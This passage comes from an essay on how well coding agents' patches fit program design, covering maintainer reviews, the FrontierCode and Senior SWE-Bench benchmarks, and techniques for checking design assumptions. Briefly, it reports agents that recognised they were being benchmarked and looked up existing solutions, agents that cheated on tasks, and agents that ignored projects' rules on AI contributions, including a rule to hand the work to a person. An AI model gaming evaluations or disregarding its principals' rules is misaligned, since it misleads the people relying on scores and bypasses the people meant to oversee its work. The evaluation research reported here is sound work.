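Kashif and colleagues warn that these checkers can miss system-wide faults, such as unclear boundaries between modules. Like SlopCodeBench, the study shows that agents produce code in which violations could easily spread, but does not establish how many assumptions the agents broke.

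### If rewriting becomes cheap

All of this might matter less if replacing a degraded program cost almost nothing. Under Lehman's first law, as Rickard quotes it, change or decay "continues until it is judged more cost effective to replace the system". Coding agents have brought that point closer. Liu and colleagues mention a C compiler for which Claude wrote nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 built and extended each program for an average of about $8. Snorkel AI remarks that rewriting an agent's entire program is often easier than extending it.

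The argument is sound as far as it goes, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that erosion makes each change cost $1 more than the one before, and that a rewrite costs $200 and resets the extra cost to zero. If *R* is the price of a rewrite and *r* the rise per change, the cheapest plan is to rewrite after about this many changes:

√(2R / r)

In this example, the best interval between rewrites is √400 = 20 changes, and erosion and rewriting together add $19.50 to the average cost of a change. If the price of a rewrite falls to $2, the best interval is two changes, and the added cost falls to $1.50.

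But the cost of a rewrite includes any damage it causes later. Suppose each rewrite has a 5% chance of losing a design assumption, and that the loss costs the shop $4,000 in wrong accounts and missing lamps. The expected loss is $200 per rewrite. Adding $2 for the agent brings the total to $202, of which a cheaper agent could save at most $2. At that cost, the best interval between rewrites is again about 20 changes.

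Even 5% may be too low. An agent that rewrites the shop from its tests produces a program that passes them, but the tests don't require it to leave old ledger entries alone. The eroded program at least contains evidence of the assumption that those entries never change, in the functions that still follow it. The analysts' copy of the ledger also remains after the rewrite and still depends on that assumption.

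The experiments so far don't show how well rewriting would work. SlopCodeBench allowed agents to start again at any checkpoint, but they seem to have done so less as the programs grew. The amount of code they changed fell from 97% of the program's size early on to 30% late. Orlanski and colleagues did not compare the extended programs with fresh ones written from the complete specification. They also excluded problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt, so a rewrite would probably not have been easy.

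Rewriting looks most promising for programs like those in the benchmark, which are small and have a written specification of everything users can observe. For the shop, someone would first have to write down what the ledger's readers rely on. They could also use that list to repair the existing program.

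## What project maintainers accept and reject

A program's maintainers are the people most likely to know what its parts rely on when nobody has written it down. They hold what Naur called the theory of the program, so their verdict on a patch that already passes its tests is the closest available measure of whether it fits the underlying model. This measure is far from perfect, because maintainers also reject patches for ordinary bugs and clumsy style, and they can miss a broken assumption when a change looks routine, as Debian's maintainers did.

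### Patches that had already passed

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, published an experiment comparing maintainers' judgments of patches with test results. It recruited four active maintainers from three open-source Python projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one from Sphinx, which generates documentation; and one from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades a patch by running tests from the developers' fix.

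Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the second half of 2025. The maintainers read 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests rejected valid patches. These 31 covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. METR therefore counted all the remaining patches that failed the tests as rejections, without having anyone read them.

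The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the state they were in when the issue was open. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any objection, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards a mergeable one. They didn't know who or what had written it. METR had mixed the agents' patches with 47 written by people, all fixes that the projects had merged.

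On second review, the maintainers accepted 68% of those human fixes and rejected about 15 that had already been merged. Most of the disagreement was over final details. On average, the maintainers rated the human fixes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable.

### What the human baseline corrects

METR adjusts for the 68% by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept for 34% of issues gets a normalised rate of 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

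METR found an average gap between test score and acceptance of 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. These gaps imply roughly the following averages for the five models.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| Normalised | 58% | 34% | 24 points |

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the agents' patches that had passed the tests, or a little under 60% after normalisation. METR says they would not merge "roughly half" of these patches even after the adjustment, which slightly overstates the rejection rate these averages imply.

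The best estimate of the gap depends on why the maintainers rejected human fixes. Dividing by 0.68 makes sense if they reject about a third of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they also accept some bad patches, the adjustment overstates how many agent patches deserve merging. For example, if they accept 10% of the patches they ought to reject, about 52% of passing patches deserve merging, not the 59% that simple division gives. The error could also go the other way. A maintainer may have recognised some of the human fixes, since the project had merged them, and accepted them for that reason. The 68% would then be too high and the normalised gap too large.

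Maintainers' fussiness about details doesn't explain the gap. METR repeated the comparison with a looser standard, counting a patch as acceptable if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard. Before any normalisation, the agents' rate on this measure was still 24 percentage points below their test score.

### Reasons for rejection

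METR asked the maintainers to sort their objections into three categories. The shop's patches show what each one can contain.

| Category | What it covers | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs | A refund button that fails for amounts with pennies |
| Breaks other code | The patch causes breakage elsewhere in the project | A write-off with no log entry, so crash recovery restores the wrong count |
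| Code quality | The patch is wordy or ignores the project's standards | A write-off that logs correctly but changes the count itself |

Objections of the first kind usually concern a plain error that the tests missed. The second kind is the closest to a broken design assumption, because the patch breaks code that relied on something it changed, although a careless edit can have the same effect.

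Code quality is the hardest category to interpret. The button that bypasses the stock function works correctly on the day of the review, so a maintainer who objected to it would have to file the objection under code quality, along with complaints about variable names. METR doesn't divide the category further, so its study doesn't show what share of rejections concerned the underlying model. Those rejections make up some part of the last two categories and perhaps a little of the first.

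The mix of maintainers' objections changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do what the issue asked. Acceptance barely rose with Claude Opus 4. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

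### What METR's reviewers could not do

The agents got a single attempt, whereas a human contributor whose patch draws an objection normally revises and resubmits it. A maintainer who says "use the existing function" may be ten minutes away from merging. So METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. Its result bears on whether a benchmark score can be read as the share of issues an agent can resolve without help.

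The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks a project normally runs on a pull request, because those no longer worked on such old versions of the code. METR instead told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. This could have made them less suspicious, or stricter about anything a style checker would have settled. METR also removed debugging files the agents had left behind and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

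Four people from three projects are a small sample. The tasks were also small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves limited room for structural mistakes. In an earlier comparison, METR looked at changes averaging more than 500 lines, but that comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff were the reviewers.

OpenAI retired the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). The paper lists known problems with such benchmarks, including faulty reference answers and models that had seen the tasks in training. If the models had seen some of the merged fixes, their patches probably resembled those fixes, and maintainers might accept fewer of the same models' patches for unfamiliar issues.

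### Maintainers' judgement as a rubric

Having maintainers review every patch from every new model is slow, and two reviewers may disagree. Maintainers can instead write down their requirements once, and a benchmark can then apply them automatically. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released such a benchmark in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers worked on the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

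Every task has a list of criteria, and the maintainer marks each one as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch. The score works like this:

- If the patch fails any blocker, it scores 0.
- Otherwise, it scores the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

Besides behaviour, the criteria check that the patch touches only the files it needs to. The agent's own tests must also fail on the old code, which would expose uninformative tests like those Qi and colleagues found in merged performance fixes. A language model judges readability and design against the maintainer's written description. Each task's author looks for loopholes by trying to get a deliberately wrong patch past the criteria, then checks that the criteria don't reject a valid but unusual patch.

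One task shows how such a rubric can catch a fault that no test of behaviour would. It comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings in many places. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that begins a warning and returns the stream, or output channel, for the rest of the message. It then had to use this function throughout the code. Warnings were to go to standard error, the channel for error messages, which C++ calls `std::cerr`. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer wanted this pattern:

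```
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes the old names.\n"
              << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this one:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes the old names.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same two lines in the same place, but the second assumes that `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` will always be the same stream. If a programmer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a file, the first line of each message will go to the file and the rest to the screen. The new function was meant to set where warnings go in one place, and Opus 4.8's patch split that decision across the code again, as the shop's write-off button did with the stock counts. The maintainer made this criterion a blocker.

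### What a low score means

Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100, and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score that Lu and colleagues report, at 6.3%. Each score is the model's average over five attempts at its best level of reasoning effort.

Such scores are lower than the quality of the code might suggest because a patch that fails any blocker gets a zero. If an agent has a 95% chance of satisfying each of a task's ten blockers, independently of the others, it clears all ten only 60% of the time. The `LOG_WARNING()` patch needed one review comment and a few minutes' work, but it gets the same zero as a patch that doesn't compile. FrontierCode also gives no score for human contributors. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human fixes they saw, so ordinary human patches might not close the whole gap between 34.3% and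 100% either.

Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark that grades with tests. Elsewhere in the announcement they apply the same figure to all grading errors, so it is unclear what it measures.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Cognition soon replaced the first version with 1.1, which gives zero to any run that unfairly looks up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In July, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 46.5% for Opus 4.8 on the 100-task set, 12 points higher than in June. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the benchmark or the way Cognition ran it.

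### Later models on FrontierCode

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. In the example with ten blockers, adding four more would by itself lower the agent's chance of clearing them all from 60% to 49%. Many of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For instance, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code that also occurs in a related part, and a good patch fixes both.

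| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The two leading models lost about 10 points, and the others lost between 19 and 27. This may be because the leaders are better at working out unstated requirements. But the tasks also grew, and larger tasks are harder in other ways.

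The standard may now be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, often because Cognition's auditors found mistakes in the merged patch. An agent that reproduced the merged patch exactly could therefore fail some of these tasks. In one case, an agent working on the audit found a security flaw in the project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

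Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because SWE-2 is its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises the model's 50.0% score on FrontierCode 1.1, and Pan and colleagues say the company applied the principles behind FrontierCode when training the previous model. Training a model on the principles behind the company's own test may make it good mainly at that test.

The results on version 2.0 are some evidence against this. Both SWE-2 and Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from, scored lower than on version 1.1, and SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models. But SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 grew slightly, from 5.8 points to 6.2, so whatever the training added carried over to the new tasks.

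The same two models also lead on a benchmark from outside Cognition. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, again with blockers for anything a maintainer would refuse to merge. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two benchmarks' results differ more for lower-ranked models. Claude Fable 5.1 was 17 points behind Astra on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* but only about 2 points behind on FrontierCode 1.1.

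### Basic and tasteful solutions

Neither benchmark's headline score distinguishes patches that don't work from patches that work but don't fit the codebase. Senior SWE-Bench, from Snorkel AI, separates them by reporting two rates. A *basic* solve passes the behavioural tests. A *tasteful* solve must also pass a language model's review of code quality and meet design preferences written for each task. Ehrenberg (2026) reported these results on 7 July in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*.

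| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 scored clearly highest on the tests but lowest on taste, meaning its working patches failed the design criteria more often than any other agent's. A company that chose its agent by test results would still have picked GPT-5.5.

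That contrast shrank within weeks. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes new results that Snorkel AI published on 30 July. GPT-5.5's tasteful rate had nearly doubled to 29.5%, while Opus 4.8's had risen only to 30.5%. This time Snorkel AI ran each model three times, used a slightly different set of tasks, and replaced the single judge with a panel of one Anthropic and one OpenAI model, partly to ease worries that a judge favours its own maker's models. Ehrenberg doesn't say which change helped GPT-5.5. The panel was slightly stricter on average, so leniency is an unlikely explanation. Whatever the cause, a verdict on taste that can change this much is much less stable than a test result.

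Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place in the new results. Each produced tasteful solutions to 33 of the 95 tasks (34.7%), but only 13 of those tasks were common to all three. Opus 5 had the highest basic rate at 62.1%, or about 59 tasks, so about 26 of its working solutions failed on design or quality.

Fable 5 showed signs of knowing that it was taking a benchmark in 49% of its trials, compared with 17% for Opus 4.8. Agents were more likely to search for existing solutions in trials with these signs, and an agent that finds the developers' own patch will probably do well on taste too. Snorkel AI restricted internet access and excluded the tasks on which an agent had cheated successfully.

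Snorkel AI sells data for training and testing AI models, so it benefits if developers believe that existing tests miss something important. It checked its judges against expert human annotators, but the judges are language models, so their assessments of a project's design don't come from people who have maintained it, as those of METR's four reviewers did.

### Whether the gap closes as models improve

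METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the gap narrowed.

A widening gap also doesn't have to mean that patches are getting worse. Judging by the number of patches that passed, the test score rose from about 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches after normalisation, their overall acceptance rate would have risen from 18% to 38%, and the gap would have grown from 13 points to 28. That growth, about 12 points a year, is close to what METR measured. On this reading, agents produced many more acceptable patches over the period, but a passing patch was about as likely to be acceptable as before.

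Newer results are mixed. On FrontierCode 1.1, Anthropic's Opus models rose from 38.5% for version 4.7 to 46.5% for 4.8 and 54.6% for 5.5, so more of their patches meet the maintainers' criteria. But the score combines behaviour with design, and better behaviour alone could account for the rise. On Senior SWE-Bench, Opus 5's basic rate was 40% higher than Opus 4.8's, which puts the older model at about 44%, but its tasteful rate was only 14% higher. Based on these rates, the share of working solutions that were also tasteful fell from about 69% for Opus 4.8 to 56% for Opus 5.

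In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) compared older and newer models' patches only on tasks that both models had solved: 71 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 56 for DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3.2. Comparing all their patches would be unfair, because a better model solves harder tasks, where good design is harder too. They then ran two code checkers on each patch. CodeQL looks for known patterns of security, reliability and maintenance problems, and CodeScene rates how easy the code's structure is to maintain.

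The newer models solved more tasks overall, but their patches were not consistently better on the tasks that both older and newer models solved. In 66 of the 71 Claude pairs, CodeQL found no difference. Even if the newer model had done better in all five remaining pairs, the result would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study therefore shows no sign of a large improvement but can't rule out a small one. It also leaves out the tasks that only the newer models could solve, and Sonnet and Opus differ in tier as well as generation.

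The checkers' results on human fixes are a reason for caution about the whole comparison. CodeQL reported that 50.5% of the developers' own fixes left the code with more problems than before, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches. Human fixes may simply have been larger. But METR's maintainers, who knew the projects, accepted human fixes considerably more often than agents' patches that had passed the same kind of tests. CodeQL, a general-purpose checker, ranks the two the other way round, so it is measuring something other than whether a patch fits the program.

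## Turning design assumptions into checks

General-purpose code checkers can't determine whether a patch suits a project, but programmers can write checks for particular design assumptions. The shop's ledger is a good trial case because its assumption that old entries never change is easy to state, and the balance tests don't test it. The faulty refund changed a purchase from −30 to −20. Its author could have made this change through the ledger's own code or by writing directly to the database table that holds the entries, and a check that catches one may miss the other.

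### Types that rule out the edit

A type defines what a program may do with a piece of data. In many languages, a compiler checks every use of the type before the program runs. The shop could define a ledger type with only two operations:

```
append(entry)    adds an entry at the end
entries()        returns a read-only list of the entries
```

The ledger type has no operation that changes an existing entry, so a patch that tries to set the second entry to −20 doesn't compile. This protection covers every input and needs no tests. It also helps reviewers, because an author who still wants to edit an entry has to add an operation to the type, which is much easier to notice in a diff than one changed number.

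The type restricts only code that uses it, so a database command can still update the table directly. The shop can prevent this by giving its programs permission to add and read rows but not to change or delete them. Neither measure checks the arithmetic, so both would allow a refund that appends −10 by mistake.

### Contracts and run-time assertions

A contract states what must be true before a function starts and after it finishes. An assertion checks such a condition while the program is running and raises an error if it is false. If the ledger is a simple list of amounts, a contract for refunds could look like this:

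```
def refund(ledger, amount):
    before = deepcopy(ledger)
    ...    # the code that issues the refund
    assert ledger[:len(before)] == before
    assert sum(ledger) == sum(before) + amount
```

The first assertion fails for the faulty refund because the new list, 100, −20, doesn't begin with the old list. The second catches the refund with the wrong sign.

The copy must duplicate the entries as well as the list. In a real ledger each entry would be an object with a date and a description, and if only the list were copied, both lists would point to the same entries. Editing the purchase would then change it in both lists, and the assertion would pass. Copying every entry in a long ledger takes time, so a team may turn the assertion off in live use. The assertion also runs only when the refund function does, so it misses a nightly script that edits the table.

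### Property-based tests

In a property-based test, the programmer writes a general rule instead of one expected answer, and a tool generates many inputs, looking for one that breaks the rule. The choice of rule matters more than the number of inputs. In the earlier example, trying every refund from 1 to 30 didn't reveal the fault because the tests checked only the balance. A test that checks whether old entries stay the same fails on the first generated refund.

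Generated inputs are most useful when a fault appears only sometimes. Suppose the refund code edits the purchase entry if the refund happens on the same day as the purchase, and otherwise appends a new entry. A test with a purchase on 20 March and a refund on 8 April would pass even if it checked that old entries were unchanged. If the tool picks both dates at random from the same year, each attempt has a 1 in 365 chance of exposing the fault. A hundred attempts would find it about 24% of the time, and a thousand about 94%. But the tool generates only the operations somebody has listed for it, so if a programmer adds a button for correcting purchases and forgets to list it, the tool will never test that button.

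### Checks on structure

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan described a systematic way to compare a design with its code in *Software Reflexion Models* (1995). An engineer draws the main parts of a system and the connections between them, then specifies which source files belong to each part. A tool extracts the real connections from the code and sorts them into three groups:

- A *convergence* is a connection in both the drawing and the code.
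- A *divergence* is a connection in the code that the drawing lacks.
- An *absence* is a connection in the drawing that the code lacks.

They applied the method to NetBSD, an operating system with 250,000 lines of code, and within a few hours an engineer had a useful overview of how it managed memory.

In the shop's design, the refund code calls the ledger, and only the ledger calls the database. If the refund code updates the table directly, it creates a divergence, because the design has no direct connection between refunds and the database. But if the ledger's code allows edits, the refund code can change an old entry through the ledger, and every connection will still match the design.

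Many projects now run simpler tests of this kind on every patch, usually by checking which files import which others. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that generates such tests from the instruction files developers write for coding agents. Import checks can't enforce every instruction. For example, one VS Code instruction forbids a component from changing another by using the other's storage keys, the names under which it saves data. Two components can use the same key without importing each other, so the tool uses a language model to look for violations. Because the model may be wrong, the tool treats its findings only as warnings.

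### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input. A programmer writes a specification, and a program checks a proof that the code satisfies it. Suppose the specification for refunds is:

new balance = old balance + refund

The faulty patch satisfies this because raising any entry by 10 raises the total by 10, so the proof would be valid even though the patch is wrong.

Adding the rule that old entries must not change excludes that patch but still allows a backdated refund. The program could append +10 today and date it 20 March. The balance would be right and the old entries unchanged, but recalculating March would give 80, while the customer's statement shows 70. The specification also needs a rule that no new entry may be dated in a closed month. Even then, a proof about the refund function holds only if nothing else writes to the table.

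In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Tony Hoare (1996), a pioneer of program proof, attributes the reliability of ordinary software to careful design review, a wide range of targeted tests, and the continual removal of errors from products already in widespread use. Removing an error depends on somebody noticing it, and the shop's analysts could use the wrong balance for years without doing so.

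### Mutation testing

Somebody has to realise that an assumption needs a check before they can write one. Mutation testing can reveal some of the gaps. A tool makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests pass on a faulty copy, they don't check whatever the fault changed.

The table shows five faults in the shop's stock function. The function adds the quantity it receives to the count, so a sale of one lamp has a quantity of −1. The only test starts with ten lamps in stock, makes this sale and checks that nine remain.

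| Planted fault | Resulting count | Does the test fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the line that updates the count | 10 | Yes |
| Subtract the quantity instead of adding it, giving 10 − (−1) | 11 | Yes |
| Add 1 to the new count | 10 | Yes |
| Delete the line that writes to the log | 9 | No |
| Reverse the sign in the log | 9 | No |

The test detects three of the five faults, a mutation score of 60%. It runs every line of the function, so its code coverage is 100%, but both missed faults concern the log. A second test that compares the count with the opening stock plus the log entries would raise the score to 100%.

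The method works less well for the ledger. The correct refund code is a single line that appends an entry. Deleting the line, reversing its sign or changing the amount gives the wrong balance, so the balance test catches all three and scores 100%. Mutation tools mostly make small changes like these, and are unlikely to produce code that edits an older entry instead. A programmer could plant that fault by hand, but only if they already knew the design assumes older entries are never edited.

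### Agents' tests and agents' patches

Wrong patches written by agents are a more realistic test of a test suite than planted faults. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 agent patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. The tasks' official tests classified 27,749 as correct and 54,830 as wrong. Twelve combinations of agent and model then wrote test suites for the tasks. A perfect suite had to fail on the old code, pass on the developers' fix, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one.

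| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with a perfect suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column reflects a severe standard, because the average task has about 134 patches and a single wrong verdict disqualifies the suite. Lu and colleagues also left out tasks whose bugs most agents could easily reproduce. The other columns better show how useful such a suite is. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patches are correct, as in the earlier retry example, and a project merges every patch that passes GPT-5.6 Sol's tests. At these average rates, it would merge about ten of the 20 correct patches, along with about nine wrong ones.

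Some of the disagreements come from unclear tasks. In one task, the Caddy web server failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. They also required an error when the setting was empty, though the official tests don't. The bug report mentions neither point. In this benchmark, "correct" means only that a patch passed the official tests, which also accept some wrong patches.

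Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, looked for wrong patches of that kind. Their tool, TestJack, takes a patch that has passed a benchmark's tests and audits it in three steps:

1. An agent lists what the task requires and looks for a requirement that the patch may break.
2. It writes a test for that requirement. The test must pass on the benchmark's reference solution and fail on the patch.
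3. A second agent checks that the task really requires the tested behaviour.

Of 4,487 passing patches from five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified but 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote new tests to avoid weak ones. One DeepSWE task involved making compressed data smaller. The agent's patch cut the end off the data, which made it unreadable, but the patch passed because the official test compared only the lengths.

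Language models decided what each task required, so the exact share depends on how they interpreted the tasks. This kind of audit would catch the edited ledger entry only if the task or the project's documentation implied that old entries must not change.

### Rejected patches as counterexamples

Once a reviewer has caught a mistake, the project can store it so that the next agent can't repeat it unnoticed. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, propose linking each stored mistake to the rule it broke. The project keeps its rules in a document called a *sketch*. When an agent makes a mistake that the sketch doesn't rule out, an authorised person approves the correct result and the new rule. For the refund, the record could contain:

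- **Situation:** the ledger holds +100 and −30, and the shop owes a refund of 10
- **Correct result:** append +10
- **Tempting wrong result:** change −30 to −20
- **Rule:** correct a ledger only by adding entries

Two automatic checks then run on selected records whenever the code changes. *Replay* carries out the refund and checks that the balance is 80, which both versions produce. *Compare* checks how the program reached that balance, and rejects an edit if the record requires an append. A person or a language model also compares the results with the sketch, in case the automatic checks miss something.

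Castle and Rubeck developed the method for a company's private system, but their published trial uses a toy program that recommends cat breeds. GPT-5.4-mini built the program as it received eight counterexamples, one at a time. In one, a Persian cat matched all of a customer's preferences, but the customer had an allergy. Three versions of the program all passed these eight cases, and Castle and Rubeck compared them on 21 others that they had withheld.

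| Version | Withheld cases passed, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the original sketch and the eight examples | 14 |
| Rebuilt from the revised sketch | 17 |
| Original code, revised after each counterexample | 16 |

These results suggest that a written rule carries over to new cases better than raw examples do, but a difference of three cases in single runs could easily be chance. The paper also proves that a program that passes the automatic checks handles the selected cases correctly, to the extent that the checks test them. The proof doesn't extend to other cases, and the version that failed seven of those had passed every known case.

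### Instruction files

Writing a rule in a context file such as `AGENTS.md` takes much less work than building a check, but it only helps if agents obey the rule. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, had a language model turn instructions from such files into scripts, then ran the scripts on agents' commits in open-source projects. On average, the commits complied with an instruction 59.8% of the time. Agents followed 54.4% of the 2,053 instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Average compliance was only 38.2% for the 40 instructions about architecture, though with so few the difference could be chance.

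The scripts were often wrong. Voria and colleagues obtained usable scripts for 62.9% of the instructions that seemed checkable, but only 71% of a sample of these scripts did what the instruction required. These figures suggest that fewer than half of the checkable instructions became correct checks. A common mistake was to treat an example in the instructions as a requirement.

A compliance rate also doesn't show that the file had any effect, because agents might have done the same without it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran agents with and without context files. The agents generally followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring as a result. But developer-written files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and context files increased costs by more than 20% on average. *Do Context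 Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable benefit in three Python projects, though it was too small to exclude a gain of up to 10 to 15 points. Both studies measured whether the code worked, so they could have missed an improvement in how well it fitted the design.

The effect also depends on the type of rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects' rules about AI-written patches. Agents sometimes obeyed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that AI wrote the patch, and three of the four did so more often after a reminder. None obeyed a rule to hand the work over to a person, even when the rule was quoted in the prompt. Without a reminder, agents opened the file with the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 runs.

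Following instructions can also cause problems. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Xu and Wu found that two popular agents followed out-of-date instruction files in about 90% of choices. If the shop moved its ledger to a new system without updating the file, agents would probably keep writing to the old system.

Sharma compared written instructions alone with the same instructions backed by automatic checks. GPT-5.2 attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. When the checks were used, the model also received reports of violations and had up to five rounds to correct them.

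| | Text only | Text and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with no violations, according to the checks | 67.0% | 88.3% |
| Patches with no objections from a separate language model | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 57.3% |

The first row shows that the agent could fix what the checks reported, but it is weaker evidence that the agent followed the instructions as intended. A separate model reviewed the patches against the same instructions and found almost no difference, though it may have been flagging other problems, as Sharma thinks. At least the checks didn't make the agent worse at its main task, and it solved 13 more of the 300.

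### Whether a theory can be written down

Naur would have expected all these documents and checks to leave something out. Drawing on Ryle, he argued that people can follow rules well or badly. If following them well required further rules, those would need rules of their own, and so on forever. At some point, a person has to recognise that a rule applies without relying on another rule.

Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase their personal data. A rule that old entries never change seems to forbid it. A programmer who understands the ledger would see that the accounts depend on the amounts and dates, so the name can be erased. Someone who knows only the rule must either refuse the request or change the entry without knowing what else that will break.

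The computer scientist Donald Knuth rejected Naur's conclusion. *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, by Miller, quotes him as saying that better documentation can "communicate everything necessary for the maintenance and modification of programs". Miller replies with Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. A person could know every fact about juggling and still be unable to juggle. Likewise, someone who has a program's theory has the ability to change the program well, and no document is itself that ability.

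This reply is correct but doesn't refute Knuth, who needs only the weaker claim that people can acquire the ability by reading. Naur's compiler story is better evidence against that claim, because group B had the documents and still missed the design, although it is only one case with one set of documents.

Advocates of design records recommend writing down the reason for each decision along with the decision. This answers part of Naur's objection. If the shop's record explains that closed months and the analysts' copy depend on old amounts, a newcomer can probably handle the erasure request correctly. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* goes further and builds on literate programming, Knuth's method of writing a program as an explanation for human readers with the code embedded in it.

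*Knowledge as Code* argues that agents remember nothing between sessions, so a program's theory has to exist outside them, mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect and run it. This explains why agents need a written theory, but doesn't show that one is possible. Code is also a poor record of reasons. For example, a reader can't tell from the line that appends a refund why editing the purchase would be wrong.

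Some small experiments support the advocates of specifications. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Code write a new coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent produced another from the same text. In Castle and Rubeck's cat program, GPT-5.4-mini passed all 21 withheld cases when it had the complete rules from the start. But these programs are small and someone could state their requirements in advance, whereas Naur was concerned with large programs and unforeseen changes.

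Research on coding agents has paid little attention to this. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 133 studies and found that they had explored knowledge of design and architecture relatively little. To test Naur's claim directly, researchers could give newcomers a large program with good design records and ask for changes that the records don't cover. The original programmers would then judge the results, as group A did.

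### When a check becomes a target

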